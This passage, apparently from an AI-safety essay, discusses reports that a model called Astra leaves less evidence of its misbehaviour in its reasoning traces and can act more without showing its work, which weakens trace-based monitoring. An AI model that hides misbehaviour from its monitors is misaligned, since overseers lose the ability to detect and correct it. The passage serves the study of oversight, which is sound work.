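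This may already have begun with Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that Astra's traces contain less evidence of its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Astra can also do more without a trace and has more control over what it writes. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

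According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says that neither the model's architecture nor direct pressure on its traces caused the decline. If so, keeping graders away from the trace would not have prevented the decline, though it still removes one cause of damage. Developers who rely on traces also have to measure how much their models can do without writing out their reasoning.
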